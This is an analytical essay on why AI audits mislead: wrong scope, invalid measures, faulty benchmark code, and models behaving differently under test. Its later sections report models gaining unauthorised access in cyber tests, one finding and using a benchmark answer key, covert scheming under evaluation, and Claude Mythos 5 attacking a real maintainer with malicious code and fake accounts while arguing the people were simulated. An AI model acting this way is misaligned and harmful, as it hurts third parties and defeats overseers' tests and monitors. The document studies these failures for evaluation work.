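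An audit that tests only the busiest systems can miss most of the risk, because traffic is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a public chatbot handles 1 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 causes a minor harm, for a total of 10 minor harms a day. An internal coding agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, and one in 1,000 causes a harm 100 times as serious, which is equivalent to 100 minor harms a day. The agent handles about 0.1% of the tasks but accounts for about 91% of the expected harm.

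Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), the report disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff "heavily used" the more capable one, Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

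Anthropic considered Model 2 a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April, so a test of Mythos 5 might have been a tolerable guide to Model 2's capabilities. It would have been a worse guide to the damage Model 2 was in a position to do, because a model that generates training data can affect every later model trained on that data. Anthropic argues that misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. If so, an audit of the public product would miss most of that risk, though it would probably cover most of a risk like self-harm among users.

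Models can also do damage during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released models. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and SiliconANGLE reports that another was an unreleased model. An auditor testing the released product with its safeguards on would have learned little about either model.

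### A guarded product and exposed weights

A company may protect its product much better than the assets behind it, a pattern that Brundage and colleagues call boundary mismatch. For its public API, the company might require an account, limit each customer's request rate and monitor for abuse, while the servers that store weights, run training and hold research code are easier to break into. An auditor who attacks only the API will correctly find it secure, but that finding does not cover the servers.

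Many of a product's safeguards are separate from the model, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model with no filters, no monitoring and no account for the company to close. Refusals trained into the weights would remain, but the thief could try to remove them with more training. The UK AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's Astra models with their cyber safeguards off is closer to this situation than a test of the public product. An intruder might also tamper with the model during training, and customers would then receive the altered version through the well-guarded API.

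Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and they suspect there are many more cases the public doesn't know about. These thefts are a reason to test the weaker boundary, but they don't measure how often it fails, because the stolen research may not have included model weights.

### Joining models, hardware and governance

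Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to judge a whole company by combining evidence about its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Models and systems include everything the company is developing or serving, along with filters, standing instructions and security features such as user authentication. An auditor needs a list of these to know how much of the whole a test has covered.

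Hardware records offer a partial check on that inventory. Suppose a company's chips ran for 100 million hours last quarter, and the training runs and products it has disclosed account for 80 million. The other 20 million might have gone to an unannounced model, to many small experiments, or to work that nobody recorded properly. Brundage and colleagues note that such a gap may mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities, or that it is trying to mislead the auditor. The hardware itself also needs checking, because someone with access to it may be able to reach the weights.

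Governance covers who decides on releases, who is responsible for each risk, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners. Knowing this also helps an auditor decide how far to trust what the company provides, since a document's reliability depends partly on who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

Anthropic's search for cyber incidents shows why records matter. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and it reported three incidents. While later assembling material for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other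 case of similar or worse severity. An auditor who accepted the original set as complete would have missed the fourth incident, however carefully they read it.

Brundage and colleagues accept audits that cover only some of the three areas, as long as the auditors together cover everything and relate their conclusions to the company as a whole. They say that at the end of 2025 outside assessors still concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, and rarely looked at safety culture or at controls across a company's whole platform.

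### When a document stands in for the company

Most outsiders can't inspect a company's internal systems, so they have to rely on what it publishes. Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that rating for METR in October, using the internal version of the report.

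METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's agreement with Anthropic was fragile, because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens with every improvement, whereas good safeguards might also contain a somewhat more capable model.

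Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who judged the monitoring from the public report would therefore probably have been too optimistic, even if every sentence in the report was true.

The reviewers also worked indirectly, relying solely on the internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that the public and internal accounts gave different impressions, but it could not establish how well the internal account matched what Anthropic did.

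A company can also be wrong about its own practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of automated filter. During those months, even an honest internal document would presumably have described the filter as working.

METR had more access when it reviewed what the August report said about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had set a threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up, and concluded, with less confidence than previously, that it had not reached that threshold. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's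 early warning threshold.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) face a similar problem because they have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

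A public document can also support a conclusion less strongly than other evidence does. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that its evidence did not establish that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the section's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

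All these reviews concern one company, which agreed to let outsiders examine its reports. They do not show whether other developers' documents are better or worse guides to what happens inside those companies.

### Whether the company is the right unit

The incidents and reviews at Anthropic support the view that the company is the best unit for judging a developer's overall risk. But narrower audits are cheaper and easier to check and compare. Two auditors can ask two chatbots the same questions and compare the scores. They would have more trouble agreeing how to weigh a badly protected server against a cautious release committee. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop a standard framework for combining such evidence.

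Clear criteria are also scarce at the company level. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. If an evaluator visited a company and reported only a high-level judgement, outsiders could hardly tell whether the investigation was any good. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would prefer evaluators to investigate specific questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

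An audit can address a specific question across more than one product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An audit of this kind can examine internal systems and still allow comparisons between companies, because it covers one risk at a time. A regulator could not use it to judge whether the same companies' model weights were safe from theft.

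Another objection is that even a perfect audit of the developer misses harm that depends on who uses the system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use the same models very differently from programmers, so an average over all uses may be misleading. They also suggest that criteria may have to be specific to a field to be measurable. One example is the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation, which treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's.

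Suppose two employers each use the same model to score 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the scores are distributed identically at both. The employers set different cut-off scores for an interview.

| | Cut-off score | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 70 | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Employer B | 90 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Employer A meets the four-fifths rule and employer B does not. The developer did not choose either cut-off and may not know about them, so an auditor could interview all of the developer's staff and inspect all of its servers without finding the problem. A hospital that ranks patients by urgency, or an agency that decides which benefit claims to investigate, makes similar choices.

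Brundage and colleagues still have a good reason to start with developers, since fixing a fault in a model improves every product built on it. But they also argue that an audit of a company using a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. This argument is persuasive for hidden faults that an employer has little chance of finding, such as tampering during training, but too strong for outcomes that an employer can count. Employer B's interview rates would fail the four-fifths rule whether or not anyone had audited the developer.

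The right unit therefore depends on what someone needs to know.

| Unit of audit | A question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What could a thief do with these weights? | How well the safeguards work in a product |
| Product | How does this chatbot or agent behave for its users? | The company's internal systems and weight security |
| Developer | Does the company control the risks from everything it builds, released or not? | How each customer uses the product |
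| Hospital, employer or agency | Does this use of the system lead to safe and fair decisions? | Hidden faults that have not yet affected any outcomes |

Someone buying a hiring tool mainly needs the last of these audits, while a government worried about stolen weights needs the audit of the developer. Brundage and colleagues accept that requiring every audit to be equally deep would make some too weak and others needlessly burdensome. Auditors can also use one another's findings. If several hospitals find the same dangerous error, the developer's auditor has a reason to look for its cause in the model.

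## When the test measures something other than the property claimed

An auditor can test the right system and still measure a property other than the one claimed. The audit then lacks construct validity, and a larger sample won't fix that.

### A health score that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial software to score patients by risk and decide who should get extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places is fixed, the software was leaving out about 62% of the Black patients who should have had a place.

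The software predicted what a patient's care would cost and used that as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But access to care is unequal, and the health system spends less on Black patients.

Suppose patients in two groups are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care next year. Patients in group A get all of it, and patients in group B get 70%. An accurate model of cost predicts $10,000 for each patient in group A and $7,000 for each in group B. If the hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, everyone in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does. A patient in group B would have to be ill enough to need about $11,400 of care to qualify.

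An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find no error in this example. Even an audit for racial bias that checked each group separately would pass the software, because the cost predictions are right for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they compared the scores with illness rather than cost. Signs of illness are an imperfect measure too. If doctors record fewer of them for people who struggle to get an appointment, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

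The same score could be valid for another purpose. If a finance department uses it to forecast next year's spending, comparing the predicted costs with actual costs is the right test.

It is often worth testing a stand-in for the property of interest. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules, gives the example of a speed limit of 55, which is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, although some people drive safely above 55 and dangerously below it. But an audit of compliance with a rule has the same flaws as the rule. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path and strike before completing a full circuit. An inspector could have correctly certified that these missiles complied with the treaty, but the certificate would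 not have shown that an attack from space was impossible.

### Multiple-choice questions and open answers

Safety tests of language models rely heavily on short exchanges that check, for example, whether a model refuses a harmful request or picks the unbiased option from a list. In August, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reported tests of several open-weight models compressed to different degrees by quantization. The compressed models still did well on the short tests, but when Ferrara asked open questions, a judge model found stereotypes in about 24% to 27% of the answers. In one question, someone running a business workshop in Lisbon and then Havana asked whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city, without asking for a generalisation about Portuguese or Cuban people.

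These figures do not show that compression causes the stereotypes, because the rate varied little across the levels tested. Ferrara also called the claim that more compression makes a model more biased "less certain", because the result depended on which judge did the scoring. The short tests may therefore miss stereotypes in uncompressed models too, so an auditor could test the exact version people download and still draw the wrong conclusion about bias.

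*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a later version of the underlying paper, shows the effect of compression more clearly. Ferrara asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype, and counted how often they rebutted it by challenging or correcting it or declining to go on. At full precision, which uses 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B rebutted 85.6% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 63.4%. Those rates changed by less than 5 percentage points in versions with at least 4 bits per weight, but fell sharply at 2.8 bits and below. The table gives the changes from full precision in percentage points.

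| Model and bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements of the stereotype | Largest drop on a short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | Under 3 |
| Qwen, 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 20.0 (multiple choice) |
| Bonsai, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen, 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 7.7 (multiple choice) |
| Gemma, 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 5.7 (refusing harmful requests) |

The short tests detected a problem in three of the four versions, which weakens the August article's claim that models keep passing them. But the tests gave little idea of what the problem was. Gemma at 2.22 bits answered every multiple-choice question on bias correctly while endorsing the stereotype in 45% of its open answers, up from 28%. Qwen at 2.79 bits passed all the short tests even though about a quarter of its open answers only repeated the prompt.

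An auditor can also count the wrong thing in an open-ended test. On a second set of prompts, which asked for advice, stories and posts, Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 11.6 points but its endorsements rose by only 1.8. Most of the lost rebuttals were replaced by responses that did what the loaded request asked without asserting the stereotype, so an auditor who counted only endorsements would have seen almost no change.

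The judges made mistakes as well. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, initially labelled 134 repetitions of the prompt as endorsements, attributing to the models stereotypes that the benchmark's writers had supplied. Ferrara then added a rule to exclude repetitions. The other judge, Gemini, measured the rise in Gemma's endorsements as 5.0 points instead of 16.9, and only Bonsai's rise was large according to both. Both judges also counted more rebuttals than a human annotator did in a sample of 80 answers, so the changes between versions are more trustworthy than the levels.

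### Five hundred prime numbers

A test can have a suitable format but the wrong questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task had 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

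Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Accuracy on such a test is the share of questions to which the model answers "prime". A program that always answered "prime" would score 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. Both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

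Narayanan and Kapoor then asked the models about 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was not. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that GPT-4 had not lost the ability to identify primes, because neither version had shown that ability. Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and then asserted, without checking, that none of them worked.

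Their own test left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. This was a sensible way to find out whether the models carried out the full check. But a model that recognised even numbers would do better on numbers picked at random, so the claim that all four versions were equally bad applies only to difficult cases.

In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues noticed that the June version had started putting extra quotation marks around its code, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. The 10% is a fair measure for a company whose software runs the answers automatically, since its product would have broken, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

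Both teams accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish behaviour, what a model does in response to a particular prompt, from capability, what it can do with the right prompt. An auditor needs to decide whether the conclusion will be about behaviour or capability before choosing the questions.

### Patients who describe their own symptoms

Medical tests of chatbots usually supply a complete case and ask for the answer, but patients have to decide what to mention and what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions someone should consider in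 each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
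| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people without one, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. An auditor who tested only the models would have wrongly expected the chatbots to benefit these users greatly.

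Some of the loss occurred before the models answered. Their answers included a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the user's first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The models could also give very different answers to similar messages. Two people described symptoms of a brain bleed in much the same words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

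More of the loss came afterwards, when people had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions to keep. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions in people's final answers were correct only 38.7% of the time.

The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat inflated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. The gap in choosing a course of action does not have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. It was about 12 points, much smaller than 60 but still enough to remove any advantage over an ordinary search.

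Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on relevant questions from medical licensing exams while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients varied less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose a right course of action every time or a wrong one every time.

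Nobody in the study was ill, and the models date from 2024. Today's models are far more capable, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with users. More medical knowledge in the model would not by itself help a user choose between a right and a wrong suggestion, though better questions from the model might.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the untested stage the "preformulation gap", because tests begin with a case someone has already put in order. It cites a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. When friends or family in the case played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The evaluation did not measure what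 users did next, but it suggests that how people describe a case still affects the advice.

### One conversation and eight weeks

Tests that leave out ordinary use can also make a system look more powerful than it is. Most evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from experiments in which people are paid to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares persuasion in this setting with persuasion during everyday use.

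Researchers built a chatbot with common features such as web search and image generation, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic at the end.

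Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

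An obvious explanation is that covert persuasion seldom happened. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, so if those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

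0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received a covert argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect in a survey experiment. An auditor who corrected the survey result only for how many people would be reached would therefore still overstate the effect by a factor of about five.

The covert arguments were probably weaker because they were brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours of the experiment, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That comparison was not randomized, but it is consistent with some of the effect having faded in the full group.

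A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully, or trained it for persuasion, might persuade people more than this deliberately restrained chatbot did. It would also be easier to catch, since even with this chatbot, people in the covert group rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But the study probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be, because the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

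The 21-point figure is still relevant to a campaign that can get voters to debate with a chatbot. But it is a poor estimate of what a company could achieve by secretly changing the instructions of an assistant that people mostly use for other things.

### How GPT-4o's flattery passed its tests

In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations, particularly those of behaviour, had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests had seemed to like it.

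That result should have been less reassuring than it looked, because people often like flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. If so, the number of favourable ratings is a misleading measure of sycophancy, because it may rise as the problem gets worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, which said that the update had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a compliment that pleases someone today may leave them with a bad business plan next month, which today's rating cannot reflect.

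Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly look for sycophancy. According to the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, the company conceded that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the scores over the testers' impressions.

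The testers' unease was a reason to ask what the existing tests did not cover, and a direct test of sycophancy, such as Wang and colleagues' paired accounts of quarrels, is not hard to run. This is easier to see in hindsight. A vague feeling that something is wrong gives a company little to act on, and testers presumably also have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

### Faults inside the audit itself

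Auditors can edit a benchmark's questions to check whether it measures what it is supposed to. If a benchmark measures truthfulness, for example, changing the layout of a question should not affect the score, but changing which answer is true should. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran this kind of check on five safety benchmarks. Their paper, *Auditing the Audit* (ICML 2026), describes five failures in their own software that a reader could not detect from the reported results.

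Some of the test's edits never reached the model. The software changed the labels on multiple-choice options, but the scoring code built its questions in a separate file that ignored the change. On two benchmarks, no edit of this type had any effect. The models would have looked perfectly stable because they were answering the same question twice.

Another fault was in the script that extracted the model's answer from its reply. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the script couldn't read 56% of one model's replies and marked them as wrong. An edit that changed how the model phrased its reply could therefore change the score even if the model chose the same answer.

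The scoring can also depart from the benchmark's design. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the software counted the more stereotypical one as correct. One model's score of 99% therefore looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. A different scoring fault appeared only while Li and colleagues were repairing the edits that had not reached the model. The new code searched for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and fell back on a default answer.

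The fourth failure affects the margin of error. Each edited question should be paired with its original, just as a person's weight after a diet should be compared with their weight before it. If the calculation draws the originals and the edited questions separately, it mixes the effect of the edits with differences between questions. Li and colleagues have the least evidence for this failure, because their example comes from a model outside the main study and they could not directly compare results before and after the repair.

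The last failure is misreading an unchanged answer. On TruthfulQA, a model's answer should change when an edit reverses the truth, but on BBQ, which tests for social bias, a fair model's answer should stay the same when one demographic group is swapped for another. Li and colleagues used a single ratio that rewarded change on both. One model's BBQ answers never changed, which could have meant that the model was fair or that the benchmark was broken. But the model was right only 34% of the time on questions with three options, about the rate expected from guessing, so its consistency was little evidence of fairness.

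A competent engineer could find the missing edits, the unreadable replies and the faulty margin of error without knowing what the benchmark is meant to measure, but would need that knowledge to find the inverted score or the misread BBQ result.

The evidence is one case study of two models and five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. The list includes only faults that Li and colleagues ran into, so it can't show how common those faults are in other audits. Two of the six checks they propose were not yet fully in place, so none of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six. Their failure to pass does not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a record of every fault they find, including what the wrong number looked like and how much the repair changed it.

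## When systems or companies behave differently under test

An auditor can test the right version in the right configuration, with a sound measure, and still get a misleading result because the test changed what the system did. The pharmacy's auditor, for example, had to assume that the chatbot would answer the same way when nobody was testing it. That assumption can fail because the model detects a test and behaves differently, or because the company prepares for a test it knows is coming.

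### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. A model may write in its reasoning that a task looks like a test. If it recognises the test without writing this down, researchers have to look for signs in its internal activity. Recognition biases an audit only if the model then acts differently, as a driver might slow down after spotting a speed camera.

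In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) collect recent measurements of how often models recognise that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic also used a technique that puts a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say so. That is plausible, but the 9% comes from a different test than the 26% and the 16%, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much recognition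 goes unspoken.

These figures don't show that any model changed its behaviour, but in March 2026 Anthropic reported a case in which one did. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, and noticed that they were oddly specific. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Finding the key took some research skill, but the score still overstated how well the model would research a question that has no answer key.

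Researchers can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing what the model thinks about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. They also found that training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

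Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between test and use the evaluation differential:

evaluation differential = rate under test − rate in use

Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of test runs, and a regulator allows at most 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the deception rate by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in use is 25%, so the model would pass the test but exceed the regulator's limit.

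Averaging a model's results across tests and ordinary use hides any difference between the two. One model might refuse every harmful request in tests and none in ordinary use, while another refuses half in each. Over an equal mix of the two settings, both models refuse 50% of requests, and a larger sample won't tell them apart. The auditor has to measure each setting separately and score both by the same rule, because a judge that is stricter with test-like transcripts would create a difference that isn't in the model. This comparison isn't possible for tasks that exist only as tests.

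How much it matters that a model may behave differently under test depends on the claim being made. If a model solves a hard problem unaided in a test, it can solve that problem, whether or not it recognised the test. Test results are weaker evidence of how often a model misbehaves. They are weakest as evidence that it rarely deceives anyone, because a model that recognised a test would have more reason to hide deception than any other behaviour.

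### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the person who runs the project to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, with its cyber safeguards switched off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*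 (2026).

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it attacked because it thought they were characters in the exercise, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so software periodically replaces the record with the model's own summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels. In each replay, Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated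 the internet's responses so that no real person was at risk. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only prepared an attack. This implies, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

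An explicit instruction therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts did. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although it was itself released in June 2026. It gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers note that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5, and similar problems in other Claude models, when it studied separate incidents. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they had no access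 to its details.

The replays leave some doubt about what the model took to be true while it was working, because a direct question may prompt a more careful answer than the task does. The results also depend on how the question is worded. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

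Järviniemi and colleagues advise auditors not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model had said that nothing was real, partly because models also say this during real work. OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Suppose a company's models said that 30% of 10,000 tests and 0.76% of a million real tasks were simulated. They would be right 3,000 times and wrong 7,600 times. A model's reasoning can also mislead the company's own monitoring. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

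### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges, again with the models' cyber filters off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting it |
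|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring, since the model mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89% of runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. That belief may have made it attack more readily than it would on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the limits of its task.

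Anthropic's later models almost never attempted delivery, but they also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time, and the later models named it much more often.

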